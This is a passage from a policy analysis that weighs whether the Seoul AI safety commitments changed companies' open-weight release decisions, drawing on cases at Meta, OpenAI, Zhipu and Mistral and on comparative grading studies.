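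Three leading companies already had a framework when they signed the Commitments. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit. Google DeepMind may have had the summit in mind, and the Commitments may have influenced later versions of all three frameworks, but the companies had accepted the basic idea before they signed.

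Meta published its first framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit opened, and wrote that the document was "in line with" the Commitments it had signed in May 2024.

| Decision | Did the company cite its framework? | Did the framework come from Seoul? | Was there another sufficient reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta withholds Muse Spark's weights (April 2026) | Only for safeguards on the hosted model | Partly | Yes, commercial |
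| Meta gives Muse Spark Open extra safety training (October 2026) | Not for the training | Partly | Probably |
| OpenAI delays gpt-oss (July 2025) | Indirectly | No | Possibly |
| Zhipu delays GLM-5.3's weights (August 2026) | It had none | It had none | Yes, the model's hacking ability |
| Mistral delays Large 4's weights (October 2026) | It had none | It had none | Unclear |

### Meta's closed launch of Muse Spark

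Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark, but it used its framework to justify a separate decision to add safeguards before putting the model into Meta AI. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, outside testers found a handful of ways to prompt the model into breaking its rules, and Meta fixed most of them before the launch. This is reasonable evidence that the framework changed a hosted product, but it shows little about the decision to withhold the weights, because Meta had designed the tests for a closed release.

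Meta's framework was also less closely tied to the Seoul Commitments by then. Meta said its April 2026 framework built on the original, which it had written for the Commitments. But California's law had required large developers to have a framework since January, so Meta would probably have needed one that spring even if it had never signed. The introduction and governance sections of the 2026 framework do not mention the Commitments.

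Meta had other reasons to keep the model closed. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that it had rebuilt its training methods and could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. A company that has just spent heavily to catch up has good reason not to give the result to its rivals. *Life After Llama* likewise connects Meta's investment to its product ambitions.

Safety concerns may have influenced Meta's decision about releasing weights even if the framework did not. Mark Zuckerberg expressed caution about openness in July 2025, about nine months before Meta reported Muse Spark's test results. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases.

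The timing weakens the case that Meta's framework led it to withhold weights. Meta released Llama 4's weights two months after publishing its first framework, and turned to a closed model, Muse Spark, only after it had reorganised its AI work and changed its business plans. Llama 4 may have been too weak to cause concern, which would make Muse Spark the first model the framework could have affected. That explanation would be easier to believe if Meta had tested Muse Spark for open release and decided against it.

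### The extra training in Muse Spark Open

Meta gave Muse Spark Open more safety training before publishing it. Meta did not say in the announcement whether the model needed this training to meet the framework's thresholds.

If the model had failed the thresholds without the training and passed with it, this would be the clearest known case of a framework changing an open release. But Meta had also trained earlier open models to refuse harmful requests. One of them, Llama 3, came out before the Seoul summit, so Meta would probably have done some safety training anyway.

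The delay is harder to assess because Meta has not publicly explained it. Ars Technica reported that Meta had promised to publish the weights within a few weeks, but Meta took more than nine. If it spent the extra time on tests that its framework requires, the delay would be better evidence of signing's effect than the training is.

This release was also the best opportunity so far to see whether the framework could stop Meta from doing something it wanted to do. Meta had publicly promised to release the weights and had commercial and political reasons to keep that promise. If it had cancelled the release after a bad test result, business strategy would not have explained the decision well. Meta went ahead, which is consistent with either the model really passing under the framework or the framework having no influence.

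Meta's decisions on its newer models also do not show whether signing affected the release of weights. As Kitson reports it, Alexandr Wang explained keeping Muse Wonder closed by citing a general practice rather than a test result.

### OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss

OpenAI's second delay of gpt-oss, in July 2025, is the best evidence that safety testing moved a release date. Sam Altman had promised to evaluate the model under the Preparedness Framework, so the delay was plausibly connected to that framework, although he did not say the model had come close to a threshold.

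OpenAI may instead have wanted to improve its model because Moonshot AI released a strong competing open model, Kimi K2, at about the same time. No public evidence confirms this, and the outside reviews and retraining that OpenAI later described make its own explanation credible.

There is no clear link to the Seoul Commitments. OpenAI had a framework five months before the summit. Its April 2025 version came after the summit and mentions fine-tuning a model if OpenAI will release the weights, so the Commitments could have influenced that provision. But OpenAI had announced its open-weight model on 31 March, which is a simpler explanation for why it addressed the subject in April.

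### Delays at companies without a framework

Zhipu and Mistral both held back weights in 2026 while outsiders tested their models, and neither had a framework, so a company can delay an open release for safety reasons without one. Neither company is known to have cited the Commitments. Zhipu said its model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected, which is enough to explain a two-week delay. Signing may still have made both companies more careful, since the Commitments call for a risk assessment before deployment.

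No similar case is known at Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere or G42, which is unsurprising for most of them. Google and Microsoft publish the weights only of smaller models, which are less likely to reach a threshold. The frameworks of NVIDIA and Cohere have no clear conditions for halting a deployment, so they seem unlikely to lead either company to withhold weights. G42 is the most interesting of the five because it publishes its most capable models and its framework has clear conditions for halting a deployment, but it has not publicly reported stopping a release because of them.

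For Anthropic and Amazon, which publish no weights, the pledge had nothing to change.

### Signatories and developers that never signed

Comparing signatories with non-signatories is another way to look for an effect. The Future of Life Institute graded seven signatories and two developers that never signed, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its risk-testing grades cover what companies did with their current flagship models, not what they promised.

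| Group | Companies | Grades for risk testing | Average overall score (A = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, with a framework | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | C+, C+, C+, D+, D- | 1.8 |
| Signed, without a framework | Zhipu, Mistral | F, F | 0.6 |
| Never signed | Alibaba, DeepSeek | F, F | 0.7 |

Signatories without a framework look just like developers that never signed, so an outsider can infer almost nothing about how well a company tests its models from its signature alone. Companies with a framework tend to test better, but the overall scores exaggerate the difference because they include marks for the framework itself and for keeping the Seoul pledge.

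But the three companies with the best grades are the three that had frameworks before the summit. Without them, only Meta and xAI remain in the first group, and their average score of 1.0 is still above the other two groups. However, comparing two companies with two others can't support much of a conclusion.

Signatories without a framework are more likely than other signatories to release the weights of their best models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which never signed, are also known for open release. However, people compare these companies with the signatories because the three release so many models openly, so they are not a representative sample of the companies that did not sign.

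One small difference favours the signatories. If Zhipu, which signed, really was the first Chinese lab to delay weights and publicly give safety as the reason, then DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which did not sign, had not done so by August 2026. But this is a single case, and Zhipu differs from its competitors in many ways besides the pledge.

None of these comparisons can prove that the pledge caused anything, mainly because companies chose whether to sign and whether to write a framework. A company with a large safety team will find both easier, and would test its models more thoroughly even without a pledge. Companies with frameworks also tend to be richer, and several face legal duties that would require a framework anyway.

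The developers that never signed also faced similar pressures from the Chinese rules and industry commitments that Zhang and colleagues describe. Comparisons of published tests may be unfair to DeepSeek, which has reportedly run tests that it did not publish.

### What the White House commitments achieved

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what voluntary promises achieve. It examines the sixteen companies that had accepted the earlier White House commitments by July 2024, ten of which also signed in Seoul.

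The researchers divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question and agreed 75.6% of the time. The whole team discussed the cases where they disagreed.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did best where publicity also helped their business, and all sixteen reported what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teaming covered all the risks named in the pledge, and only those two had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

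The companies did worst on protecting "proprietary and unreleased" weights, the promise whose wording the Seoul text repeats. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta, NVIDIA, Cohere and IBM. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure is impossible, because no company earned more than two of the three points, and with eleven zeros that limits the average to 21%.

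A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. It may protect its weights well but say little about how, since a detailed description could help a thief. Some high scores are also weak evidence that a company kept its promise. The average score for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies without models that generate them received full marks.

The study shows how much companies could document. It had no control group and did not measure what companies were doing before they signed, so it cannot show how much the pledge changed their practices. Some or all of the practices behind the 53% might have existed without the pledge.

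The differences between companies suggest that other things mattered more than signing. All sixteen had signed, so signing can't explain why OpenAI scored six times as high as Apple. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. The ten companies that also signed in Seoul averaged 63%, and the other six averaged less than 40%. Some of those six, such as Palantir and Adobe, are not mainly developers of frontier models, but the gap is consistent with the suspicion that the Seoul commitments attracted companies that were already doing more.

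Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, for instance six months after signing, what they did about each promise and whether the promise changed their actions. The Seoul commitments do not include that comparison. They did improve on the White House pledge in one respect, by requiring a specific document by a specific date, so outsiders can say with confidence that Mistral missed the deadline.

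### The case that the pledge mattered

Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR counted in December 2025 appeared after the summit. The pledge may not have prompted all nine, but the timing suggests that it prompted Meta's and xAI's, which were both first published in the month of the deadline. Meta also refers to the Commitments in the first sentence of its framework. Meta had released models openly for years, and the pledge seems the most likely reason that it set out that month the conditions under which it would stop.

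Even if a framework has never stopped a release, it can still be useful because it gives outsiders a standard to judge the developer by. Critics of Meta had no such standard when Llama 3.1 came out, but by October 2026 they could ask whether Meta had done the retraining that its own rules require before an open release.

Companies also publish more about their tests. Meta's report on Muse Spark is more than 150 pages long and compares the model with its competitors on dozens of measures, including some on which Meta did badly. Meta introduced these reports alongside its 2026 framework. The legal deadlines probably helped, but California law requires only summaries, so it does not explain the level of detail.

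The laws may be the pledge's most important effect. California's legislators built on what companies were already doing, and Zhang and colleagues see the EU, American states and companies converging on the same approach. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supplied the template before Seoul, but twelve companies following it made a stronger basis for a law than three would have. If a prosecutor penalises a company for publishing weights in breach of its own framework, the Commitments will deserve some of the credit.

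### The case that it did not

Business strategy explains almost every known release decision at least as well as the pledge does. Companies that sold access to closed models before the summit kept their best models closed. Those that relied on openness to attract developers, such as Mistral, kept releasing weights. Meta changed its practice when it changed its strategy, not when it signed or when it published its framework.

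The design of the pledge makes this unsurprising. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it can choose ones that its next model is unlikely to cross. Ten months after the deadline, eight signatories had no framework that METR would count, and none of them faced a penalty. Several companies have since weakened their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements by leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct, and called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

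Companies also had little reason to expect the British government to enforce the pledge by law. When *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reviewed its record, the government had still not introduced the binding rules it had promised.

The pledge could have done some harm. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company that has changed nothing appear to have taken significant action. Governments that believed the problem was being handled might then have been slower to pass laws. Frameworks have spread into American and European law, which suggests that the pledge did not delay legislation everywhere, though it may have done so in Britain.

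The argument that signing did not change decisions about releasing weights is stronger than the argument that it did. The evidence that the pledge had an effect is mostly about documents and tests, and it includes no example of a company withholding weights it would otherwise have released.

### What would settle the question?

Dated internal records would be the best evidence, especially Meta's early deployment plans. The framework probably changed the decision if Meta first planned to release Muse Spark openly and switched to a closed release after seeing the biology results, but probably not if Meta planned a closed release from the start.

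For Muse Spark Open, the most useful evidence would be test results from before the extra safety training, after it, and after an attempt to undo it. The full report Meta promised in October could resolve much of the question if it describes the internal process behind the decision, as the framework requires. The July 2025 records of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would show which tests the group wanted before gpt-oss was released, and whether anyone raised Kimi K2 as a reason to wait.

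Connecting any of this to Seoul would take testimony from the people who wrote the frameworks, who could say whether Meta would have written one without the Paris deadline. A draft from before May 2024 would suggest that it would have, and a message assigning the work because of the deadline would suggest that it would not.

Outsiders are unlikely to see such records unless a company publishes them, an employee discloses them or a court case makes them public. Illinois's audits could establish whether a company followed its framework, but an auditor would have no particular reason to ask why the company adopted one.

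A cancelled release could provide clearer evidence in the future than these records do. If a signatory announced that it would publish a model's weights, had a strong commercial reason to do so, and then cancelled because the model crossed a threshold in a framework written to meet the Seoul commitments, it would be hard to argue that the pledge made no difference.
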